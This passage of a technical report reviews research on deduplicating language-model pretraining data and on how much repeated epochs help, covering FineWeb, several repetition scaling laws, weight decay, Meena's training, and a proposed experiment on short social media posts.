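Lee and colleagues reported no disadvantages to deduplication, but said they hadn't investigated its negative consequences. Penedo and colleagues found some while building FineWeb. They ran MinHash across 96 snapshots of Common Crawl together, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models trained on a sample of this text scored little better than models trained on text that hadn't been deduplicated. When the researchers deduplicated each snapshot separately, 20 trillion tokens remained and the models did clearly better.

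To find out why, the researchers examined a snapshot from 2013. The global method had removed about 460 billion of its tokens and kept 31 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, then trained one model on it and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted passages. A plausible explanation is that a useful page often stays online and so appears in many snapshots, while pages that appear only once are more often junk.

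Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters of hundreds of thousands of documents, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried four milder global methods on top of the separate deduplication, such as keeping one page per web address or one copy of each line, but all four lowered the scores.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used the number of copies of a document as a sign of its quality in *FineWeb2*, a corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages. They deduplicated each language globally but recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates, then checked how often their quality filters rejected documents from clusters of each size. In French and most other languages they checked, the filters rejected unusually high shares of both the documents with no copies and the most copied ones. The researchers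 repeated documents from the best cluster sizes up to ten times and kept one copy of those from the worst. Models trained on the result generally did better than models trained on the same text without the repeats.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar approach for an open model. Its developers remove near-copies from the whole corpus and then repeat selected documents on purpose, so they decide how often the model trains on a text, rather than leaving it to how often a crawler found it.

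An experiment at Tencent supports keeping some copies within documents too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 30-billion-parameter models on versions of an educational web corpus. The models averaged 51.9 on eight benchmarks without further deduplication and 51.5 after MinHash, which removed 84% of the tokens. Also removing all but one copy of each repeated line or sentence gave 52.1. A rule that kept more copies of short or less common passages gave 52.9, although suffix-array removal was almost as good at 52.8.

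Both this experiment and the FineWeb tests probably understate the harm of leaving duplicates in place. The FineWeb models trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 20 trillion available. A document with ten copies would appear in a sample that size 0.2 times on average, but a full training run would include all ten. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that small tests provide little information about this effect.

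It is also unclear whether a moderate number of copies would indicate quality on a social platform. A web page can accumulate copies because people maintain it for years or several newspapers carry the same story, but people may copy a post because it is funny or a political campaign asked them to, and bots may repeat it as advertising. None of the experiments above tested platform posts separately.

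### What deduplicated posts no longer show

Removing copies also removes information about how common a phrase is. Suppose 600 of 1,000 comments on birthday photos say "happy birthday" and the other 400 are all different. If a program keeps one copy of each comment, the greeting's share falls from 60% to 0.25%. A model that matched the deduplicated comments exactly would treat the greeting as rare, and its loss on the whole greeting would be about 6, compared with about 0.5 for a model that matched the original comments.

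Many developers would accept this, since they want knowledge from their training data more than a realistic imitation of comment sections. But a company that trains on comments to make its assistant respond naturally has a reason to preserve how often people use each phrase. Deduplication could even make the comments less representative of ordinary behavior, because unusual users would supply a larger share of what remains.

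Deduplication also removes information about popularity. If 5,000 people repost a rumor and one person posts a correction, the rumor and the correction each count once. This may protect the model from a coordinated campaign, but it also hides when thousands of people have endorsed a piece of advice. Weighting each post by its number of copies would restore that information, but it would also restore the influence of any bots.

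The rule proposed by Wang and colleagues is meant to remove duplicates but spare short expressions that people reuse naturally, and its effects show how hard that compromise is. With the published settings, a 150-character passage that occurs ten times keeps six copies, but one that occurs 1,000 times keeps only one, so the passage that was more common before deduplication is rarer afterward. Passages shorter than 100 characters are exempt unless adjacent text is also marked for deletion, so every copy of a 60-character comment stays if each comment is a separate document.

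Results also depend on what the developer treats as a document. "Congratulations!" means something different below a wedding photo than below a job announcement. If each reply is its own document, exact hashing deletes one of the two. If each document also includes the photo's caption or the original post, the two documents differ, and document-level methods keep both.

Platform owners know which account wrote each post and when, so they could keep a greeting that a thousand people typed independently and remove an advertisement that one account posted a thousand times. A program given only the text cannot tell these two cases apart.

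## How often can the same text be repeated before it stops helping?

A developer who has filtered and deduplicated a corpus may still have enough compute to train on more text than remains. The simplest response is to train on the corpus again. A second epoch nearly always lowers the validation loss, but usually by slightly less than using the same compute on new text would, and the gap grows with further epochs. Measuring the improvement from each extra epoch helps a developer decide when to stop, while the gap shows how much the shortage of text raises the loss.

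Researchers have made both comparisons for dense models, mostly on web pages. A 2023 formula is still the usual starting point, but work from 2025 and 2026 has replaced parts of it, mainly because the formula cannot represent overfitting.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. Most of the text came from C4, one of the web corpora that Lee and colleagues had deduplicated.

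In one set of experiments, the researchers kept compute constant and changed only the share of unique text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one epoch on 178 billion. Models with 4.2 billion parameters did about equally well on 19 language tasks after one to four epochs, and worse after more. When training ran for 44 epochs, validation loss began to rise partway through.

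The pattern was the same on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus. Python code could also supplement a limited supply of text, filling up to half the training budget without lowering scores on language tasks.

In the journal version, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) also tested whether duplicates within the corpus affect the best number of epochs. Models with 146 million parameters, trained on 100 million unique tokens, did best at 59 epochs with or without extra deduplication. This is some evidence that duplicates within a corpus don't lower the best number of epochs. But Lee and colleagues found near-copies in only about 3% of C4's documents, so the test is a poor guide to comments that mostly resemble one another.

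In the same paper, Muennighoff and colleagues argue that the developers of Galactica, a science model with up to 120 billion parameters, stopped training too soon. They stopped after 4.25 epochs because validation loss had risen slightly at the start of the fifth. Muennighoff and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new epochs, but the loss soon began falling again.

### A formula for the value of repeats

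For training without repetition, researchers often predict loss with the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, the third is the loss added by having too little data, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Researchers estimate the constants from training runs.

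To account for repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller number, the effective data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−r/R*)).

Here U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of extra epochs (R − 1), and R* is a constant that controls how quickly repeats lose value. The assumption is that each epoch is worth a fixed fraction δ less than the one before. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) expresses this as the sum U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …], with one term per epoch. The exponential formula is a smooth approximation of that sum.

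The fitted value of R* was about 15, which gives these results:

| Epochs | Total worth, in epochs of new text | Worth of the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.59 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 10.48 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 14.89 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16 | 0 |

Training on the same text for four epochs is equivalent to training once on about 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much. No amount of repetition helps more than training once on 16 times as much new text.

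A later version of *Will we run out of data?* (2022) uses this estimate to forecast when the supply of text will run out. Based on the estimate, repetition could multiply the effective size of a dataset by 3 to 15. The forecast assumes a factor of no more than 5, because getting close to 15 would take an impractical number of epochs.

The formula can estimate how much moderate repetition helps, but not when to stop, because effective data can only increase with r and so predicted loss never rises. Yet the 44-epoch runs did get worse during training. Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of the fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training and that better regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting) should prevent the problem. They also tried a variant in which the exponents α and β shrink with repetition. It allowed for the possibility that repetition does harm,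 but it underestimated how quickly the benefits of repetition fade, so they kept the original formula.

### Adding a cost for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, took a different approach. They counted every repeated token at full value in the data term and then added a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + r))^β + P·r·N/U.

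The penalty for repeating text grows with the number of extra epochs and the number of parameters per unique token. A large model trained on little text has more capacity to store the details of individual documents, so it overfits sooner.

The researchers trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on samples of FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. They estimated the coefficient P at 0.023. This version of the formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among the runs that repeated data, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants, in which the penalty grows faster than linearly with r, explained 99%.

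The four-constant version can be worked through for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens:

| Epochs | Cost of too little data | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Loss is lowest at about eight epochs. The model is worse after 16 epochs than after eight, though still far better than after one.

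Lovelace and colleagues also refitted the 2023 formula to their own runs and got an R* of 7.75 instead of 15. At that value, four epochs would be worth about 3.5 epochs of new text, and training on the same text could never be worth more than 8.75. When they fitted the formula to the 2023 C4 runs with up to 64 epochs, they got 23.8. The value of 15 is therefore specific to one set of runs and one rule for excluding failures.

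The two groups gave opposite advice about how to spend extra compute when text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing the number of epochs slightly faster than the size of the model. Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and fewer epochs, and traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law. In their 2023 study, Muennighoff and colleagues had taken these constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, but the constants explained only 71% of the variation in the 2023 study's own one-epoch results. Refitting the constants raised that figure to 99% and reversed the recommendation.

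A larger model also did better in a direct test. With 500 million unique tokens and the same compute, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs reached a perplexity of 17.7. A model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, the size and epoch count calculated from the 2023 law, reached 19.3.

### Weight decay as a remedy

Weight decay is a common form of regularization that shrinks each weight slightly toward zero at every training step. A weight stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. This makes it harder for a model to retain details that help with only a few documents.

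Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing power. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs made the models worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together for each size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual setting. With these settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew:

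L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

where N is in billions of parameters. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. Strong weight decay therefore didn't make unlimited repetition useful, but it did allow larger models to benefit from the same text.

The limit of 3.43 depended on the training method as well as the text. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models with 300 million parameters lowered the estimated limit to 3.34. Training each model for more epochs with less weight decay lowered it further, to 3.27. The researchers estimated that using larger models and averaging more of them would match the standard method's best result with about one fifth of the data.

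Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut Lovelace and colleagues' penalty, P, from 0.023 to 0.007, or about 70%, and raised R* in the older formula from 7.75 to 13.97. With 250 million unique tokens and the largest compute budget tested at that size, the stronger weight decay lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. But it also increased the loss after a single epoch at every compute budget, so a developer with plenty of new text has no reason to use it.

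Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that strong weight decay also changes which formula fits best. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuning the settings for every combination. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every model. In the experiments, larger models gained more. The researchers therefore put model size and data inside the same term:

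L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

where ρ controls how sharply the limiting factor switches from model size to data. To test the law, they fitted it to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted those with 400 million. Its typical error was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla law and 0.033 for the 2023 formula.

This law predicts the best loss a developer can reach after tuning, so it doesn't include the number of epochs, and developers can't use it to choose that number. The best runs used 16 to 64 epochs. One epoch was too few for such small datasets. With 100 million unique tokens, the largest model's loss was 5.30 after one epoch and 3.34 with the tuned settings.

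Xu and colleagues also trained models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, in addition to the original. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives a repetition law for these models. Most of the large advantage they seemed to have in learning from repeated text disappeared once ordinary models were trained with strong weight decay.

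### Do larger models need fewer epochs?

In tests on web pages from Common Crawl, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found that the best number of epochs, or passes through the training text, fell as models grew unless they also got more unique text. When every model trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, at 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number stayed close to 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

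Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeats directly. They compared each repeated run with models of the same size that had trained for one epoch on different amounts of new text, and found the amount U_eq that gave the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U)/(T − U),

where T is the total number of tokens processed. For example, if four epochs on 1 billion tokens match one epoch on 3 billion, each repeated token is worth two thirds of a new one.

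A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. After that, the value depended on the length of training relative to the size of the model. At eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average, or did harm, in runs with 5 total tokens per parameter, but they kept about 65% of their value in runs with 300. The number of epochs at which the average value falls to one half was roughly

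2.7 × (T/N)^0.24,

or between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and between ten and eleven at 300.

About a quarter of the runs that repeated text and had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text, an outcome the effective-data formula rules out. Training on each part of the corpus several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats across epochs, even though the token counts were identical.

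Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, showed that the best number of epochs for a small model can be a poor choice for a larger one. They repeated 100 million tokens of specialist text and mixed in general web text, which made up 20% of training. Training a 520-million-parameter model with the number of repeats that was best for an 80-million-parameter model raised its loss by 0.85 on medical papers and 2.49 on court decisions. The larger model did best with 8 repeats of the medical papers and 12 of the court decisions. Each extra repeat also lengthened training and added general text, so these repeat counts aren't directly comparable with the best number of epochs for a corpus on its own.

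Their solution was to fit a trend to results from three small model sizes and keep three candidate repeat counts instead of one. For both corpora, at 200 million and 520 million parameters, the three candidates included the best of the seven repeat counts originally tested.

Model size and the amount of text don't account for all the disagreement between studies:

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Weight decay | Best number of epochs |
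|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 146 million | 100 million | 0.1 | 59 |
| Xu and colleagues | 140 million | 100 million | 0.1 | 16 |
| Xu and colleagues | 140 million | 100 million | 0.8 | 32 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million | 200 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| Chai and Xiong | 127 million | 1 billion | None | 15 |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 million | 3.2 | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 3.2 | 8 |
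| Chai and Xiong | 2 billion | 1 billion | None | 4 |

Most of these studies tried only a few epoch counts, often doubling each time, so a twofold difference may mean little. The gap between 59 and 16 epochs is harder to dismiss, because the model size, amount of text and weight decay were nearly the same. For a model and corpus of that size, the trend that Chai and Xiong fitted to their runs without weight decay gives about four epochs. The studies also differed in their corpora, learning rates and model designs, and nobody has isolated which difference matters most. A developer therefore can't assume that the best number of epochs in one study will hold under a different training recipe.

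### Repeating one part of a mixture

Developers rarely repeat everything equally often. They may use new web text throughout training while repeating a small collection of textbooks. The number of repeats for the scarce part is

repeats = h × T/U_s,

where h is its share of training and U_s is its number of unique tokens. If German text makes up 5% of a run of 10 billion tokens, and only 50 million tokens of it are available, the model sees each one ten times.

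*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with more than 2,000 training runs on models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The scarce text was German, French, Swahili, mathematics, science papers, Wikipedia or the best-rated web pages. In the German experiments, the best number of repeats rose to between 15 and 20 as training grew longer. The researchers attribute this tolerance for repetition to the steady supply of new general text, which acts as regularization. Larger models overfitted sooner, but before that point they reached a lower loss on the scarce text than smaller models did.

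Their law applies the 2023 formula only to the scarce part and counts the general text in full:

effective data = (1 − h)T + τ·D′.

Here τ is the value of a token of scarce text relative to a token of general text. The predicted loss also includes a penalty proportional to h. On German text, the law explained 95% of the variation in later stages of training held out of the fit, while a version of the 2023 formula that treated all tokens alike failed completely. But like the old formula, the new law can wrongly predict falling loss. If h stays fixed, effective data keeps growing and predicted loss keeps falling, even though measured loss on German text eventually rose in runs with a large share of German.

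The experiments with web pages suggest that including somewhat lower-rated pages works better than repeating the best ones many more times. After 30 billion training tokens, repeating the top-rated 1% of pages gave a loss of 2.80, while a broader selection from the top 10% gave 2.33.

A company with a social platform probably has a huge supply of posts and comments to mix in when it repeats scarcer text, such as encyclopedias and textbooks. These experiments suggest that mixing in general text can make this repetition safer, but they used web pages as the general text, and nobody has tested whether short, formulaic comments would work as well.

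### From 178 billion tokens to 30 trillion

The largest run in these studies used 900 billion tokens, and the largest controlled comparison between repeated and new text used 178 billion. Meta pretrained Llama 4 Maverick and Scout on roughly 120 and 220 times as many tokens as that comparison. The more recent studies are even smaller. Lovelace and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million unique tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Lozhkov and colleagues that successfully repeated data in a run of trillions of tokens, but we can't tell from that run how much better new text would have been.

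The gap looks smaller if the ratio of text to parameters is what matters. The 8.7-billion-parameter model that trained for four epochs had about 5 unique tokens per parameter. The hypothetical run from the LessWrong thread, with 750 billion active parameters and three epochs over 30 trillion tokens, would have 40. If that model is treated as dense, its three epochs are equivalent to 86 trillion new tokens under the 2023 formula, instead of 90 trillion. By Chai and Xiong's estimate, repeated tokens in such a run would fall to half their value after eight to nine epochs.

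The penalty formulas give less consistent estimates. Under Lovelace and colleagues' one-coefficient version, repetition would add about 0.001 to the loss of the hypothetical run. With the same fitted constants, training on 90 trillion new tokens instead of 30 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.003, so repeating would still be worthwhile. The four-constant version gives a penalty of about 0.03, which would make three epochs worse than one. Refitted with strong weight decay, it gives a penalty close to zero. All three versions fit the small experiments well, but their predictions differ widely when extrapolated this far.

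The 2023 comparison gives some reason to trust the simpler version, which predicts a penalty of 0.014 for the 8.7-billion-parameter model, close to the measured difference of about 0.012. The four-constant version with ordinary weight decay predicts 0.038. The check is rough because the two studies used different corpora and tokenizers, but it favors the first LessWrong commenter's view that three epochs would do little harm.

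That conclusion applies to ordinary text in dense models, and none of these experiments repeated a corpus of social media posts. More of the training text may also be redundant for a larger model, as *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* reports for texts with the same meaning. If so, a small experiment would underestimate how much repetition a corpus contains even in the first epoch.

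## Does repetitive text lose its value sooner?

The formulas in the previous section use one repetition rate for the whole corpus, so they don't count the copies that social media text already contains within a single epoch.

Evidence suggests that repetitive text loses value sooner than diverse text when a model trains on it for many epochs, but that the difference is small over the first three or four. None of this evidence comes from a controlled test on short posts.

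### Three epochs of a repetitive corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100 tokens. Sixty of them occur once each, and the other 40 are ten copies of a four-token template such as "happy birthday to you". After three epochs, the model has seen the template 30 times and everything else three times. The repetition rate R is 3 for the corpus as a whole, but the model has seen the template ten times as often as that. New text from the same source would also contain the template:

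| | One epoch | Three epochs | Three times as much new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the model sees the template | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Different tokens outside the template | 60 | 60 | 180 |
| Times the model sees each of those | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The template wastes 40% of the compute in every column and would waste just as much if the comments were new, so repetition changes only the other 60% of the tokens. This supports the earlier suggestion that low diversity could narrow the gap between repeated and new text.

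This reasoning assumes that surplus copies are merely useless. They could also do harm if a model uses up capacity memorizing them.

### When a small part of the corpus repeats

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues tested for this kind of harm in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained models on 100 billion tokens, typically drawing 90% from text the model saw once and 10% from a small subset it saw many times. They measured loss on separate text that included none of the repeated data.

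A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the repeated subset was 0.1% of the training tokens and the model saw it about 100 times. Its loss was nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters. Repeating a larger subset fewer times did less damage, and so did repeating a tiny subset many more times. The researchers suspect that in the middle range of repetition, a model can memorize the subset, but only by using a large part of its capacity. Consistent with this, the damage peaked roughly where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

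Repeated training data harmed copying more than general prediction. The researchers tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times, which a model can mostly predict by looking back. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated data, some models did as badly on this test, at the worst repeat count, as models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most about 15%. The repetition also weakened induction heads, parts of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. A small rise in average loss can therefore hide a larger decline in a specific skill.

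All these models trained on the same amount of text, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) scaled the amount of text with model size. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on deduplicated educational web pages, again with 10% of the tokens from repeated documents, and tried up to 20,000 repeats.

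The repeat count that raised the loss most was about 1,400 for the smallest model and 155 for the largest. The repeated documents contained about 50,000 tokens in the first case and 4.5 million in the second. Across the experiments, the worst count raised the loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%. Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a small rise can cancel out the benefit of a lot of compute. With a tenth of its training tokens repeated at the worst count, the largest model only matched a run without repeats that used 67% of the compute.

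The worst repeat count followed the trend

R_peak = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ / N^0.96,

where N is the number of parameters, so it is about nine times lower for a model ten times larger. The trend can't continue indefinitely. For models with more than about 60 billion parameters, the formula gives a worst count below one, which is meaningless. Chudnovsky and colleagues interpret it more loosely, as a sign that a model's capacity to memorize grows faster than its compute budget.

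They also found a similar peak in linear regression, a much simpler method, when the model lacks some of the relevant variables. The missing variables make each example partly misleading. These errors tend to cancel across many different examples, but they add up across copies of one example because every copy contains the same error. A few copies have little influence. When a handful of examples are copied many times, the model can fit them exactly without much effect on its other predictions. The harm is greatest between these two extremes.

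This suggests that on a social platform, chain messages, song lyrics and advertisements that people post a few hundred times each could do more damage than the most common greetings, because there are many such texts and each has its own details to memorize. A model needs very little capacity to store "Happy birthday", even if it occurs a million times.

In both experiments, the researchers chose at random which documents to repeat, so a document's frequency in training gave no useful information about the test text. On social media, by contrast, a greeting that is common in old comments is also common in new ones, so a model that learns its frequency predicts new comments better. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much natural repetition harms predictions on the same platform. They may be a better guide to its effect on predictions of other text, such as encyclopedia articles.

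The repeat counts were also far higher than a developer would choose for a whole corpus. Chai and Xiong tested uneven repetition at lower counts on 45-million-parameter models. Some models drew half of their training tokens from text they saw twice, and others drew a third from text they saw four times. Both groups had the same number of unique and total tokens. Concentrating the repeats raised the loss in all 18 comparisons, but the average increase was a negligible 0.004 bits per byte (loss per byte of text instead of per token).

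### Different words with the same meaning

Comments can also say much the same thing in different words, such as "gorgeous", "stunning" and "so beautiful" under a photo. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* examined whether a model learns different things from such texts. For 1,000 educational web pages, the study compared each page's gradient (the direction in which training on the page would change the model's weights) with the gradient of an altered version, such as a translation or a copy with about 5% of its words deleted.

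In weaker models, the gradients depended largely on surface features such as the language and capitalization. In stronger models, a page and its translation changed the weights in much more similar directions than two unrelated pages did.To quantify the redundancy in a corpus, the researchers used an effective number of meanings,

K = 1/Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the share of texts with meaning i. The toy corpus can serve as an example if it is divided into 25 four-token pieces, each with its own meaning except for the ten copies of the template. The template then has a share of 0.4 and each of the other 15 pieces has a share of 0.04, so K is 5.4. By this measure, 25 pieces are about as varied as five or six equally common ones.

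If all meanings are equally common, training on n texts is equivalent to training on about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent texts. Here ρ is the fraction of the variation in gradients that depends on meaning, and it rises as models improve. Suppose a million comments express 1,000 equally common meanings. They would be equivalent to about 91,000 independent comments if ρ were 0.01, but only 2,000 if it were 0.5. These values of ρ are hypothetical, and the formula describes the training signal, not the final loss.

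The study's training experiment is less direct. The researchers couldn't train models large enough to recognize when two documents mean the same thing, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. They drew documents at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million, so models saw more copies when the pool was smaller. A small pool did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew quickly with model size, up to 344 million parameters. The results make it plausible that paraphrased comments become redundant for a large model, but don't measure how much they would raise its loss.

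### What compressibility predicts

If a text compresses easily, a model might also learn most of what it contains sooner. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, tested this on artificial languages. He wrote six grammars of increasing complexity, generated text from each, and trained models with 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens. He measured compressibility as H, the compressed size divided by the original size. This is the inverse of the compression ratio used earlier, so a low H means repetitive text. H ranged from 0.11 to 0.61 across the six languages.

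Models learned the more compressible languages faster. When Pandey fitted the Chinchilla law to each language, the constants changed with H. The loss from having too little data is B/D^β, and the exponent was roughly

β = 1.55 − 2.34H.

Doubling the amount of text removes about 53% of this loss at an H of 0.2, but only 23% at 0.5. A model therefore runs out of useful things to learn from compressible text sooner, so a developer with such text should put more of the compute into a larger model and less into additional text.

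This applies to new text as well as repeats, since every model trained for a single epoch. It is consistent with Instagram comments being worth little, but it doesn't show that a second pass is worth less than new comments. The fitted constants are also unreliable. In four of the five fits that Pandey lists, the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters is negative, which is impossible for a loss, and in one case it is −1,693.

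This measure may not identify repetitive comments. Pandey compressed each training sequence separately, and gzip can barely compress a six-word comment on its own. A million nearly identical comments could therefore look complex unless a developer first joined them into longer sequences. The theoretical paper *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) predicts that loss falls more slowly with additional data when the data are more redundant. Pandey found the opposite, though the two papers define redundancy differently.

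### Repeating different kinds of text

Chai and Xiong tested this more directly by training a model with 59 million parameters separately on seven sources, repeating 200 million unique tokens from each. The loss fell for at least four epochs on every source. By 16 epochs, it had risen most on the sources with the lowest token entropy, a measure of how evenly a text uses its vocabulary. The correlation between entropy and the rise in loss was −0.89, and ranking the sources by gzip compressibility gave the same order. GitHub code had the lowest entropy, and its loss ended 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books didn't rise.

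In the runs where larger models got proportionally more text, about three epochs worked best for code and four for web pages. Training on code for twelve epochs was worse than training for one, but with web pages twelve was still better than one.

The sources differed much less early in repetition. On five sources, including code, a second epoch gave 98% to 101% of the improvement expected from the same amount of new text. This is the best evidence that repeating fairly repetitive text once works nearly as well as adding new text.

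Code differs from books in many ways besides entropy, and because there are only seven sources, it has a large influence on the correlation. The prediction for tweets also depends on which measure is used. Rosillo-Rodes and colleagues found that tweets have higher word entropy than books, so by that measure they should withstand repetition well. Their near-copies and templates, most of which word entropy misses, suggest otherwise.

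Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, repeated web pages, code, academic papers and Wikipedia up to 32 times and found that loss rose in nearly the same pattern for all four. This is substantial evidence against a simple rule that links the type of text to the number of useful epochs. However, they trained every model on the same total number of tokens, so more repeats meant less unique text, whereas Chai and Xiong kept the unique text fixed and trained for longer. All four sources also consist mostly of long documents. Jha and colleagues did find signs that dense models get worse faster when at least half of the repeated web text is unfiltered.

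Other results don't fit a simple rule either. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that mathematical text lost little value over four repeats, while results on Wikipedia got sharply worse beyond two. But Lee and colleagues had found that fewer than 0.4% of Wikipedia articles had near-copies, so if Wikipedia does lose its value sooner, duplication among its articles can't be the reason. A model may need many different articles to learn many different facts, and repeating some articles can't supply the facts found in others.

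### Meena and its 164 epochs

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on social media text for 164 epochs. Its dataset had 867 million pairs, each with a message from a public social media conversation and up to seven of the messages before it. The dataset contained 61 billion tokens, so Meena trained on about 10 trillion tokens in total.

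The researchers reported that a model of this size could overfit the dataset, which surprised them because there were about 23 unique tokens for every parameter. To reduce overfitting, they used dropout at a low rate of 0.1. Dropout randomly switches off some of a model's units at each training step so that the model can't depend on any particular combination of them.

Meena performed well for its time even though its training repeated the same conversations 164 times. Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation, and the average of the two scores was 72% for Meena, 86% for people and 56% for the best existing chatbots in the comparison.

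However, the Meena paper gives little evidence of how quickly the conversations lost their value. It doesn't report at which epoch overfitting began or compare 164 epochs with a smaller number, so the model might have been just as good after 20. It also doesn't compare the conversations with web text, which can also cause overfitting, so overfitting alone doesn't show that a corpus lacks diversity. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 134 million parameters did best after about five epochs on a tiny sample of Korean web pages. By 32 epochs, its validation loss had risen by 2.83, or by 1.58 when the researchers replaced some training tokens at random.

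Meena's data were also less repetitive than a raw comment feed, because Adiwardana and colleagues removed any message that occurred more than 100 times, messages that largely copied the one they answered, and accounts with "bot" in their names. But their method also added some repetition, because a message could be the reply in one pair and part of the context in several others.

### An experiment on short posts

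No published curve shows how the value of short posts changes with the number of epochs. To produce one, researchers could train models on a billion unique tokens of posts and replies for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, and compare each result with a single epoch on the same total amount of new posts. The longest comparison would need 16 billion tokens. Pfeffer and colleagues counted the original tweets and replies from one day of 2022, which come to roughly 5 billion tokens at about 30 tokens per tweet. Four days would therefore be enough, although that count includes every language. Each number of epochs would need its own complete training run, because intermediate results can be misleading. In one of Chai and Xiong's comparisons, the ranking of two ways of repeating text reversed in the last tenth of training.

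The researchers would then repeat the runs on other text. They would use web pages as the usual reference, and web pages cut to tweet length to test whether length matters by itself. They should use three versions of the posts: unfiltered, without exact copies, and without near-copies. If the loss rose early only on the unfiltered posts, the copies would be the cause. If it also rose early on the shortened web pages, length would be the more likely cause. The researchers would also need several model sizes, because the worst repeat count and the effect of shared meaning both appear to change with size.

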